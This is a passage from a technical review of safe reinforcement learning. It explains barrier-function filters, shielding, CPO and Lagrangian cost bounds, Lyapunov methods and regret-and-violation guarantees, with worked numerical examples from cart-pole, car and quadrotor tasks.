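The unknown term d depends only on the state, so it can represent wind or friction but not an error in how strongly actions affect the system. The pendulum test contains such an error. The effect of a torque on the pendulum's angular velocity is inversely proportional to its mass times the square of its length. The rough model overstates both mass and length by 40%, so it understates the effect of the torque by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. The Gaussian process can probably correct part of this error as long as the policy takes similar actions in similar states. The pendulum stayed within its limits, but the theorem does not strictly apply to this experiment.

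In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (July 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier methods, including that of Cheng and colleagues, for assuming that the effect of the action is fully known. To address this, they model the unknown part of the dynamics as d(s, a) = d₁(s) + d₂(s)a, where d₂(s) is a correction to the gain that can vary with the state. The model is control-affine, meaning that the next state is linear in the action for any given state, so the filter's problem remains a quadratic program.

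They fit the model by a form of linear regression on 100 random features, each a sine or cosine of a random combination of the state variables. The regression inverts a matrix that grows with the number of features, not the number of measurements, which avoids the main computational burden of a Gaussian process. Solving the filter's problem for a cart and pole took 0.38 milliseconds on average, compared with 2.51 milliseconds for a version whose features did not keep the action linear, though the two versions used different solvers.

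Approximations of this kind tend to underestimate uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues instead measure it directly with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error bars from past errors. After each step, they record the difference between the predicted and observed values of the barrier condition. They then require the condition to hold with a margin that would have covered about 98% of those differences. In the example above, a margin of 0.03 would raise the minimum next h from 0.1 to 0.13 and lower the largest allowed action from 0.25 to 0.175.

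They ran 100 simulations for each of two systems, starting from equations with the wrong masses and, for the cart's pole, the wrong length. A run counted as safe only if the system never left its safe set during training:

| Method | Cart and pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with no safety filter | 0% | 0% |
| Barrier filter without the margin | 19% | 0% |
| Barrier filter with the margin | 100% | 98% |

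A learned correction to the gain was not enough to prevent violations without a margin for the remaining error, but the violations were small. For the cart, h is 1 at the centre of the safe set and 0 at its edge, and its lowest value in each run averaged −0.013. If the cart was at rest at that point, it was less than 2 centimetres past the limit of 2.5 metres.

The theory behind the margin is weaker than these results might suggest. Zhou and colleagues state a 98% guarantee for each time step, which would still permit a violation in most long runs. Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that past and future data are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not matter, which is not true of data from a robot that is still learning. Zhou and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that widens or narrows the margin after each step, but its standard guarantee covers the long-run fraction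 of errors, not the probability of an error at any particular step. The high success rates are thus mostly an experimental finding, and all the experiments were in simulation.

### States with no safe action

A filter can choose a safe action only if one exists. A car travelling towards a wall at 30 metres per second, with brakes that decelerate it at up to 8 metres per second squared, needs about 56 metres to stop. If h is the distance to the wall, h is still positive at 40 metres, but no action can prevent the crash. A valid barrier function would have to subtract the stopping distance. Cheng and colleagues assume that the user supplies a valid safe set, which they describe as a significant assumption because such sets are hard to compute.

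Their filter includes a slack variable ε in case the problem has no solution. The slack relaxes the barrier condition but is heavily penalized, so the filter uses as little of it as possible. They prove that if the slack never exceeds ε_max, the system stays in the slightly larger set where h ≥ −ε_max/η. With η at 0.5 and slack of at most 0.01, the position in the earlier example could reach 1.02. But the slack has to stay within ε_max throughout the larger set, and for the car it does not, because the required slack keeps growing as the car approaches the wall.

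Conflicting goals can also leave the filter without a solution. Kushwaha and Biron describe a filter that enforces both a Lyapunov and a barrier condition on the cart and pole. Near the end of the track, the cart may have to move further out to bring the pole upright, which would violate the barrier condition. Designers usually put the slack on the Lyapunov condition, so the cart stays on the track and the pole takes longer to settle. Kushwaha and Biron warn that researchers choose slack penalties ad hoc and that slack can hide a systematic error in the model. Slack keeps the software running, but the designer has to monitor how much of it the filter uses.

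### Shields built from a finite model

One way to find a valid safe set is to simplify the system until a computer can examine every state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied this approach to reinforcement learning in 2018. The designer builds a finite abstraction of the parts of the environment that matter for safety and writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot never enters this area". An algorithm then computes which actions are safe in each state, and the resulting shield blocks or replaces all others.

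The core of the computation is a process of elimination. For example, suppose a robot moves along a row of numbered squares with a wall at square 10. Its speed is between 0 and 3 squares per step, and it can change its speed by 1 before each move. The algorithm first removes every state in which the robot is at the wall. Then it removes every state from which every action leads to a removed state, such as square 9 at speed 2, where even braking moves the robot to the wall. In the next round it removes square 7 at speed 3, because braking leads to square 9 at speed 2. It stops when a round removes no states. From every remaining state, the robot has at least one action that keeps it among the remaining states, and the shield allows only such actions.

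This guarantee is not probabilistic and covers all of training, but it holds only if the abstraction includes everything the real system can do. If braking sometimes fails because the floor is slippery, the abstraction has to include that, and the algorithm will then remove more states. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) notes that this early form of shielding works only for discrete states and actions, because computing a shield for continuous ones requires too much computation.

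### Filters that keep a way out

A predictive filter checks each action as the system runs, instead of computing the safe set in advance. In model predictive shielding, the designer provides a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. Before the system executes a proposed action, the filter predicts the next state and simulates the backup policy from there for a fixed number of steps. If the simulation ends in a state where the system can safely remain, the next state is recoverable and the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

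The proof is by induction. The system starts in a recoverable state. Each action the filter approves leads to another recoverable state, because the filter has checked that it does. Each action of the backup policy does too, because it follows a path already known to be safe. Banerjee and colleagues report that the method can handle continuous, high-dimensional systems, since it simulates one path at a time instead of examining every state.

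But a backup policy that ignores the task can make the agent very cautious. A robot that stops in front of every obstacle is safe but may never reach its goal, because it never experiences a way around the obstacles during training. Banerjee and colleagues call the resulting loss the recovery regret. It is the average gap between the best return achievable from the states where the backup takes over and the return from taking the backup action there and then acting optimally.

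Dynamic model predictive shielding instead uses the backup policy mainly to test whether states are recoverable. When the learner proposes an unsafe action, a planner searches for a short sequence of actions that passes only through recoverable states and has the highest predicted reward. It uses the learner's value function to estimate rewards beyond the end of the sequence. If the planner finds no suitable sequence, the backup policy takes over. The learner also receives a large penalty whenever it proposes an unsafe action, so it learns to avoid such actions.

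On 13 simulated tasks, the new method intervened 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding and earned 29% more reward after training. Banerjee and colleagues also prove a bound on the recovery regret that shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead. The computation needed for planning grows exponentially too, but they found a fairly short horizon was enough in practice.

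These proofs treat the simulation as exact. Banerjee and colleagues object that barrier functions tend to require closed-form equations, which many reinforcement learning problems lack, but their method still needs a simulator that predicts the next state correctly. If the car's brakes can slow it by only 6 metres per second every second, instead of the simulated 8, it needs 75 metres to stop instead of 56. The filter would still approve a state 60 metres from the wall, and the backup policy would crash the car. The planner of Koller and colleagues reduces this risk by carrying a statistical error bound along the predicted path, but the bound usually widens with each step, so the planner becomes more cautious the further ahead it predicts.

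### Caution and the size of the system

Each of these methods compensates for model error by being more cautious, so the most direct way to reduce that caution is to improve the model. In the method of Cheng and colleagues, new data narrow the error bars and the filter intervenes less. Kushwaha and Biron also describe filters that estimate disturbances while the system runs, so the designer can allow for the current disturbance instead of the worst possible one, but the guarantee weakens if the estimate is wrong. They add that barrier methods are less developed than Lyapunov methods for enlarging the safe set during exploration.

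The size of the system is a harder limit. Kushwaha and Biron summarise the main obstacle for each technique as follows:

| Technique | Main obstacle to larger systems |
|---|---|
| Lyapunov condition checked on a grid | About 8 state variables at most |
| Neural network as the certificate | About 100 state variables at most |
| Barrier filter | The filter may have no solution |
| Combined Lyapunov and barrier filter | The two conditions may conflict |

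The two numbers are the reviewers' rough summary, not measurements. The figure of 8 already seems high for a grid, since eight variables would require 10¹⁶ points at 100 points per dimension. At 10 points per dimension they would require 10⁸, as many as the cart and pole at 100, but the margin would have to be about ten times larger, so fewer states would pass.

Barrier filters have no comparable limit on the number of state variables, because the optimisation at each step solves only for the action and the slack. The quadrotor of Zhou and colleagues has nine state variables and four action components, and its filter's optimisation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. But the designer still has to find a valid barrier function and an accurate model, which becomes harder as the system grows. Cheng and colleagues kept their Gaussian process manageable by training it on only the latest 1,000 or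 so measurements.

The simulated humanoid from the CPO experiments has 102 state variables, just over the limit of about 100 for neural certificates. Even within that limit, a neural certificate needs a proof that covers the states between its training samples. Kushwaha and Biron describe one approach in which a verifier searches for states that break the certificate's condition and adds them to the training data until it finds no more. They report that this is hard to scale to high-dimensional control.

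## Proofs of safety without a dynamics model

Most model-free proofs bound a policy's average cost, which an algorithm can estimate from recorded transitions, but don't guarantee that each next state is safe. The bounds hold only up to an error term, which is sometimes larger than the cost itself.

### One update of Constrained Policy Optimization

Each round of CPO starts by running the current policy π_k and using the recorded data to estimate the policy's average discounted cost, J_C(π_k), and two advantages. The reward advantage A(s, a) is the extra reward expected from taking action a in state s and then returning to the policy, compared with following the policy throughout. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the same quantity for cost. If braking leads to an expected future cost of 3 and the policy's usual mix of actions leads to 5, the cost advantage of braking is −2.

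Advantages would give the exact cost of a new policy if the algorithm knew which states that policy would visit. It has data only from π_k, so it averages over the states that π_k visited and the actions that the new policy would choose there. This approximation is good when the two policies are similar, so the update limits the change as well as the cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

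The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, averaged over the visited states. The factor 1/(1 − γ) converts a per-step average into a discounted total.

Solving this problem exactly is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so Achiam and colleagues replace the reward and the cost with linear approximations around the current parameters, and the divergence with a quadratic one. With a single cost limit, the simplified problem has a closed-form solution that includes a weight on the cost. CPO computes this weight from scratch at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method carries it over from one round to the next. CPO then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the original conditions. If no step inside the permitted region can meet the cost limit, CPO takes its recovery step,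 which only lowers the cost.

### A bound larger than the maximum cost

Achiam and colleagues prove that after an exact update the new policy's expected discounted cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \epsilon=\max_s\Big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\Big|$$

Here d is the cost limit, δ is the largest permitted divergence, and γ is the discount factor. The term ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage over the old policy.

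Suppose γ is 0.99, δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.1. Then √(2δ) is about 0.141, and the slack added to the limit is 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. A policy with a cost of 1 at every step, forever, has a discounted total of only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the theorem rules out nothing, whatever the limit. Reducing the slack to 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, about 20,000 times smaller, and learning would be extremely slow.

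Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that penalizes every change in the policy to keep the cost exactly within the limit. When the discount factor is close to 1, the penalty is so large that the policy hardly changes, so they give up the exact guarantee in CPO to allow larger steps.

The theorem still explains why the method works as well as it does. The slack goes to zero as δ does, so the cost estimate is trustworthy for small enough changes to the policy. The slack does not build up over training, because every update starts from a new estimate of the current cost. The bound is loose because of long horizons, which shrink the squared term in the denominator. With γ at 0.9 and the other values unchanged, the slack is only 1.3, against a maximum possible cost of 10. The bound describes the worst case, and in the simpler experiments CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit. The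 theorem is a good argument for the algorithm's design, but a user could not rely on it to certify a machine as safe.

Estimation error weakens the guarantee further, because the theorem assumes exact averages and an exact solution. J_C(π_k) is estimated from a finite batch of episodes. For the policy described earlier, which has a cost of 500 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 11, against a limit of 25. The advantages come from a learned critic, and the step comes from the simplified problem rather than the exact one. The bound includes none of these errors. ε can't be measured from data either, because it is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has never visited. Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety margin for this reason, and in their experiments the margin offset almost all of the approximation error.

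### The penalty weight as a controller

In a Lagrangian method, the penalty weight ν is roughly proportional to the sum of all past excesses over the cost limit. With the limit of 25 and the step size of 0.01 from the earlier example, suppose the cost in four successive rounds is 45, 45, 35 and 25. The weight rises to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and stays at 0.5 in the fourth round. The weight is at its highest even though the cost has fallen to the limit, so it continues to push the cost down and begins to fall only once the cost is below the limit. By the time the weight is low enough for the agent to pursue reward again, it is too low to keep the cost within the limit, and the cost rises past it again.

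Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this rule as integral control, one of the three parts of the PID controller that engineers use in thermostats and cruise control. They added the other two parts. With e_k for the excess cost J_C(π_k) − d in round k, the weight becomes, in simplified form,

$$\nu_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_P\,e_k+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\Big)$$

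The proportional term, with gain K_P, responds to the current excess and falls to zero when the cost returns to the limit. In the example, a K_P of 0.02 gives total weights of 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so the weight is high early on and starts to fall while the cost is still above the limit. The derivative term, with gain K_D, responds to the trend in the cost. If the cost climbs from 5 to 20, a K_D of 0.01 adds 0.15 to the weight before the policy exceeds the limit.

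Stooke and colleagues support this with a 1988 analysis showing that the policy's parameters and the weight together behave like a mass on a spring. The proportional term adds friction, so the oscillations die out sooner. The derivative term works by anticipation but can itself cause instability. They assume exact gradients and leave the choice of gains to future work. In practice, cost measurements are noisy, and the derivative term subtracts one from another. If each measurement has a standard error of 11, the difference has a standard error of about 15.

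In their experiments, the PID rule damped the oscillations on a task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons. *Saute RL* (2022), which introduced a competing method, reports no significant difference between the PID rule and an ordinary Lagrangian version of TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to goals, the PID rule had a mean cost of 13.7 per episode during training, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of 83 or more. Better control of the weight can steady the average cost, but it does not limit the cost of individual episodes.

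The right weight also changes as the agent learns. In one of the CPO experiments, a four-legged robot trained with a Lagrangian method stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Running made violations more rewarding, and they rose sharply before the weight could increase enough to prevent them. When Achiam and colleagues started the weight at 1,000 on simpler tasks, the policy met the limit but could lose a substantial part of its reward.

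### What zero duality gap proves

Lagrangian methods do have a strong theorem behind them. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, compare two problems. One is the CMDP itself, which asks for the best reward within the cost limit. The other, called the dual, finds the best penalised reward for each weight and then chooses the weight that makes this value smallest:

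$$\min_{\nu\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\Big[J(\pi)-\nu\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\Big]$$

The dual value is never lower than the best reward in the CMDP. In general it may be higher, and the difference is the duality gap. By the theorem, the gap is zero for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition).

This is surprising because the CMDP is not convex in the policy, and a zero gap usually depends on convexity. The proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Reward and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies also belongs to some policy, so the problem is convex in the frequencies. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the result and concludes that a constrained problem seems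 no harder than an unconstrained one, apart from having to find the right weights.

However, the theorem compares two optimal values and does not describe the policies a learner produces during training. In the earlier example, the fast route has a cost of 50 and the slow one a cost of 0, under a limit of 25. If the fast route earns a reward of 10 and the slow one 5, the best policy mixes them equally and earns 7.5. The dual also gives 7.5, at a weight of 0.1. The best response is always to take the fast route, whose cost is twice the limit, when the weight is below 0.1, and always to take the slow route when it is above. At exactly 0.1, both routes score the same, so the penalised problem does not favour the equal mix. A learner that solves this problem perfectly in every round can therefore alternate between costs of 50 and 0 forever, and meet the limit only on average over the rounds.

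Convergence proofs also tend to assume that the penalty weight changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may then break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Using a neural network introduces another error. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total of ε in every state, its visit frequencies differ from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the bound is 1, while completely different frequencies would differ by 2.

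### Lyapunov functions for a cost budget

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out to keep every policy within the CMDP limit during training. In Berkenkamp's pendulum experiment, a Lyapunov function showed that the system settles. Here it puts a ceiling on the cost still to come:

$$L(s)\ge c(s)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[L(s')\big],\qquad L(s_0)\le d$$

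where s′ is the next state, s₀ is the starting state, and L is never negative and is zero once the episode ends. If a policy satisfies the first inequality in every state, each step's cost comes out of L, so the expected total cost cannot exceed L(s₀) and therefore cannot exceed d.

Constructing L requires a baseline policy that already meets the limit. Suppose the baseline has an expected cost of 2 per episode, the limit is 5, and episodes last 30 steps on average under the baseline. The unused budget of 3 comes to 0.1 per step. L is the baseline's expected future cost plus 0.1 for every expected remaining step, which adds up to exactly 5 at the start. In each state, the new policy may use any mix of actions whose expected future value, measured by L, exceeds the baseline's by at most 0.1. This condition is linear in the action probabilities, so a small linear program can find the best mix.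 The improved policy becomes the next baseline, and the process repeats.

Chow and colleagues prove that, in the exact version of the method, if the first policy in this sequence stays within the limit, all later ones do too, and that performance never gets worse. Their proof that the method reaches the optimal policy requires the baseline to be close enough to that policy, which is hard to check.

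The exact version computes these expectations from known transition probabilities, so it uses a dynamics model. The model-free versions instead use one neural network to estimate future cost and another to estimate the number of steps remaining. Safety then depends on both networks having low errors, but the analysis includes no threshold for them. If estimation errors allow an extra increase of 0.1 at every step, the expected total in the example could reach 8 instead of 5.

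In experiments on a grid of 625 squares, the model-free versions started from random policies instead of the safe baseline that the theory requires. Once they found a safe policy, all later policies stayed safe. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extended the approach to robots by projecting either the policy's parameters or each action onto the set that the Lyapunov condition allows. It claims safety throughout training, "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation".

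Kushwaha and Biron describe a similar obstacle as the key challenge for model-free Lyapunov methods: without a model, it is hard to approximate how fast the Lyapunov function changes along the system's path.

### Learned critics and learned barriers

The critics in these methods learn partly from their own predictions. After each transition, the algorithm moves the estimate for a state and action towards the observed cost plus γ times the estimate for the next state. If the largest mismatch between estimate and target over all states and actions is e, the error in the predicted total can grow to e/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, a mismatch of 0.01 can become an error of 1. A low training loss does not rule this out, because the loss is an average over recorded transitions and can be low even when e is large.

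The critic's errors also tend to do the most harm where it underestimates cost. An optimiser selects actions with high reward and low predicted cost, so it favours actions whose cost the critic has underestimated.

A program can learn a barrier function in much the same way. Let g(s) be the safety margin in a state, such as the distance to a wall. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin that the agent will ever have if it takes the safest available actions from then on. For a deterministic system it satisfies

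$$V(s)=\min\Big(g(s),\;\max_a V(s')\Big)$$

A car that is 40 metres from a wall and needs 56 metres to stop has a margin of 40, but its safety value V is about −16. States where V is zero or positive form the largest safe set, and each of them has an action that leads to another such state. V is therefore a valid barrier function, and an algorithm can learn it from transitions without equations of motion.

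Oh and colleagues report that solving for V numerically does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. A neural network can handle more, but without a formal guarantee. Errors in its estimate of V matter most at the edge of the safe set, where a network that overestimates V by half a metre will classify states as safe even though the car cannot stop from them. A designer could require V to exceed a positive margin, but would need an upper bound on the network's error to choose that margin.

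### A shield that uses a learned critic

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) explicitly includes the critic's error in its guarantee. Its algorithm, ProSh, gives the agent a risk budget, the expected discounted cost it may still incur. The policy proposes actions and assigns a budget to each. A backup critic estimates the lowest future cost possible after each action, and a backup policy takes the action with the lowest estimate.

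The shield first raises each action's budget to at least the critic's estimate. If the average of these budgets then exceeds the budget available, the shield mixes in the backup action with just enough probability to bring the average down to that limit. For example, ignoring discounting, suppose the agent has a budget of 10, its proposed action needs 16 and the backup action needs 4. The shield chooses the backup action half the time, since (16 + 4)/2 = 10, whereas ordinary shielding would forbid the proposed action.

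If Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, the expected discounted cost of any shielded policy is at most

$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where x₀ is the starting budget, which must be large enough to cover the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost. The bound applies during training as well, and to any shielded policy, however large the last update was. With an error of 0.1 it is much tighter than CPO's over long horizons, although Δ and ε measure different things:

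| Discount factor | Maximum cost, at 1 per step | CPO slack, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 | ProSh slack, Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 140 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 14,000 | 200 |

Part of this advantage comes from starting with the critic's total error. If the critic misses its training target by up to e, its total error can be e/(1 − γ), and the slack becomes 2e/(1 − γ)², with the denominator squared as in CPO's bound. At a discount factor of 0.99, a miss of 0.001 would then allow a slack of 20.

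ProSh needs no dynamics model and learns its own backup policy. However, it needs a critic that is accurate everywhere, so it still requires knowledge of the consequences of every action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list conditions under which Δ goes to zero, such as exact learning on a finite table with sufficient exploration. But sufficient exploration means repeatedly trying every action in every state, including the dangerous actions the shield is meant to prevent. Early in training, Δ may be large, and the agent cannot measure it. The researchers acknowledge this gap and suggest a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy.

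ProSh was tested on six simulated tasks, with three training runs each. Its cost stayed within the limit throughout on the two speed-limit tasks, and after a few steps on the two circling tasks. The two navigation tasks were harder, and ProSh still had some violations on them. The proof that shielding preserves the best achievable reward covers only deterministic environments. Even with a perfect critic, the safety guarantee limits only the expected cost.

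### A filter that is trained first and verified afterwards

In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) aim for the stronger guarantee that the system stays in its safe set at every step. They start from a predictive filter for a linear system, where state s and action a lead to the next state As + Ba, and the matrices A and B are known. The filter solves a quadratic program at every step, and an engineer normally derives the program's constraints from A and B.

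Yin and colleagues keep the form of the program but use reinforcement learning to set the numbers in its constraints. The training reward penalises both violations and changes to the proposed action, and gives a bonus when the filter leaves the action almost unchanged. To save time, the filter runs a fixed number of solver iterations, such as ten, instead of solving the program exactly.

The solution of a quadratic program satisfies a known set of equations, which makes the filter easier to verify than an ordinary neural network. The certificate uses these equations to search over all states in the safe set and all proposed actions for a case in which the next state falls outside the set. If no such case exists, the filter is safe forever, because the same argument applies at every step. The search problem is not convex and is hard to solve exactly, so Yin and colleagues propose a conservative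 relaxation, which may fail to certify a safe filter but cannot certify an unsafe one.

Only the training is model-free. Verification still requires a dynamics model, because the verifier uses the linear model As + Ba to check where the next state falls. If A and B are wrong, the certificate is wrong too. The certificate also depends on the solver finding the exact solution, which it may not do in ten iterations.

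The published tests give violation rates but no computed certificates. On a simulated cart and pole, the learned filter had no violations in 100 episodes at any noise level, while a filter derived from a linear model could not find a solution at the highest noise level. The simulation used the nonlinear equations of motion, so the learned filter could adapt to effects that the linear model leaves out, and a certificate based on the linear model would not have covered this experiment. Without a certificate, 100 episodes without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3% of episodes, at 95% confidence. The filter also learns from penalties for violations, so it offers no protection during its own training.

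### Optimal learning behind a perfect filter

Oh and colleagues address the common worry that a filter limits how well an agent can learn. They require the probability of ever entering a failure state to be zero, and assume that every episode starts in the largest safe set and that a perfect filter exists.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Because a perfect filter blocks all unsafe actions and no others, an agent behind it can follow any safe policy but no unsafe one. The best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, therefore achieves the same return as the best safe policy. The filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on such problems also converges here, even if the agent has no information about the filter.

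This result about learning is useful, but it assumes safety. The filter contains all the knowledge about which actions are dangerous. If it blocks too many actions, the agent stays safe but may lose reward, and if it blocks too few, the safety claim no longer holds.

Oh and colleagues trained a safety value network and a fallback policy with model-free reinforcement learning, then used them in two filters for a simulated car. One filter relied on the network's value for the current state. It led to fewer safety violations than CPO or an unfiltered learner, but errors in the network still allowed some. The other filter used the fallback policy as the backup in a form of model predictive shielding, and it had no violations in any of the five training runs on either task.

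That result depends on a simulator that predicts the car's motion correctly and on knowing in advance that a stationary car is safe. The violation counts cover only the task policy's training, after the filter had learned from its own experience. On a physical car, the second filter would need a dynamics model for its simulations.

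## Proven bounds on data and violations during learning

Model-based and model-free algorithms can be compared directly on CMDPs with finitely many states and actions, where an algorithm can keep a separate estimate for every state. Researchers have proved bounds on how much reward an algorithm loses while learning in these CMDPs and how far it exceeds the cost limit. The model-based bounds are stronger, but the best of them require a policy already known to be safe.

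### Regret and cumulative violation

Suppose there are S states and A actions, and the agent learns over K episodes of H steps each. It follows policy π_k in episode k, and π* is the best policy within the cost limit d. With J and J_C as the expected reward and cost of one episode, the two totals are

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J(\pi^{*})-J(\pi_k)\big),\qquad \text{Violation}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)$$

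A useful bound on either total grows more slowly than K, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero.

In this form, episodes under the cost limit can cancel violations in other episodes. One episode with an expected cost 10 over the limit and another 10 under it add up to zero, whereas the total is 10 if negative terms count as zero. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that a bound that allows cancellation guarantees safety only for the final mixture of policies, not during learning.

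Regret can cancel too, because a policy that breaks the limit may earn more than the best safe one. In the earlier example with a limit of 25, suppose a learner alternates between the fast route (reward 10, cost 50) and the slow one (reward 5, cost 0). Its total regret and total violation are both zero after every second episode. Without cancellation, 10,000 episodes give a regret of 12,500 and a violation of 125,000. This stricter violation total still uses each policy's expected cost, not the cost of individual trips.

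### Optimism with a learned model

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) analysed a model-based algorithm called OptCMDP in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and uses the counts to estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs. Each estimate has an error bar that shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n visits. Before every episode, the algorithm picks the best policy for the most favourable CMDP within the error bars, and follows it.

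This optimism applies to costs as well as rewards. If an action has an average cost of 0.3 after 100 visits, with an error bar of 0.1, the algorithm treats its cost as 0.2. After only four visits, the error bar would be 0.5 and the algorithm would treat the cost as zero. The agent therefore tries unfamiliar actions and sometimes breaks the limit, but each attempt improves the estimates. If the agent exceeds the limit by about 1/√k in episode k, the total excess over K episodes is about 2√K, or 200 for 10,000 episodes.

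Efroni and colleagues prove that regret and constraint violation both grow at most as √K over K episodes, even when good episodes don't offset bad ones. Their algorithm doesn't need to know a safe policy, as long as one exists. But before each episode it must solve a linear program with about S²HA variables, which is a million for 100 states (S), 10 steps per episode (H) and 10 actions (A).

They also analysed less computationally demanding versions that use a Lagrangian penalty, but could prove √K bounds only with cancellation. They believed this weakness came from the underlying optimisation method, not their analysis. Müller and colleagues later found a model-based Lagrangian algorithm with sublinear regret without cancellation. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni, 2024) then achieved a rate of √T for both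 total regret and total constraint violation over T episodes, improving on the T^0.93 of an earlier policy-optimisation method.

### Starting from a safe policy

To avoid violations altogether, an algorithm has to be pessimistic about costs. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced OptPess-LP, which adds the error bars to the estimated costs instead of subtracting them. If the error bars are valid, a policy that meets the limit with these inflated costs also meets it with the true costs. With high probability, the error bars are valid in every episode.

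At first the error bars are so wide that no policy passes, so the user must supply a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the limit by a margin m. The agent follows it until the estimates improve enough for the algorithm to consider other policies. Pessimism also discourages the agent from trying unfamiliar actions, so the algorithm adds a bonus to their rewards. A smaller m requires a larger bonus, and the regret bound grows as 1/m.

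*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) kept the pessimism about costs but reduced its effect on exploration. Its algorithm adds a reward bonus and chooses the most favourable transition model within the error bars. It too has no violations in any episode, with high probability, and its regret bound is smaller by a factor of √S.

The DOPE paper tests its algorithm on a problem with three states in a circle (S = 3), two actions (A = 2), six steps per episode (H = 6) and a cost limit of 3. The starting policy was designed for a limit of 0.6, which leaves a margin m of 2.4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theory bounds use of the starting policy at about S²AH⁴/m² episodes for DOPE, or about 4,000 here, and about 29,000 for OptPess-LP. Averaged over 20 runs, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP broke the limit, but OptPess-LP kept to the starting policy for much longer and had high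 regret. OptCMDP had low regret but large violations.

Liu and colleagues also considered a user who knows what safety margin is achievable but has no policy that achieves it. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, keeps total violation below a constant, however long it runs. The constant can be large: in the three-state problem, its first term alone is about 36,000, ignoring logarithmic factors, which would allow the maximum violation of 3 in each of the first 12,000 episodes. The bound also allows safety margins in later episodes to offset violations in earlier ones, and the proof relies on this.

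### Triple-Q and its virtual queue

*A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) introduced Triple-Q, which keeps one table of expected future reward and another for the constraint. It updates both directly from observed transitions, without estimating transition probabilities. In the earlier example with 100 states, the two tables hold 20,000 numbers in total, and each update takes a few arithmetic operations.

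The third component is a single number Z, the virtual queue, which tracks accumulated violation. Wei and colleagues state the constraint as a minimum on a useful quantity, but it can be rewritten as a limit on cost. In that form, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward minus Z/η times the expected cost, where η is a constant. After each block of episodes, the algorithm updates Z:

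$$Z\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;Z+\hat J_C-d+\epsilon\big)$$

Here Ĵ_C is the average estimated cost in the block, and Z/η acts as the weight in a Lagrangian method. The update differs from the usual one mainly in the safety margin ε, which makes Z rise even when the cost is exactly at the limit.

Triple-Q has to keep the weight fixed long enough to learn good values for it, because changing the weight changes the agent's behaviour and makes the old value estimates out of date. It holds the weight fixed for blocks of K^0.6 episodes, so in a run of 10,000 episodes the weight changes only about 40 times. After each block it resets its visit counts so that new data can replace the old estimates quickly. With this block length, the main sources of error all contribute regret of order K^(4/5). A model-based learner has an advantage here because the transition probabilities don't depend on the weight,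 so all its old data remain useful.

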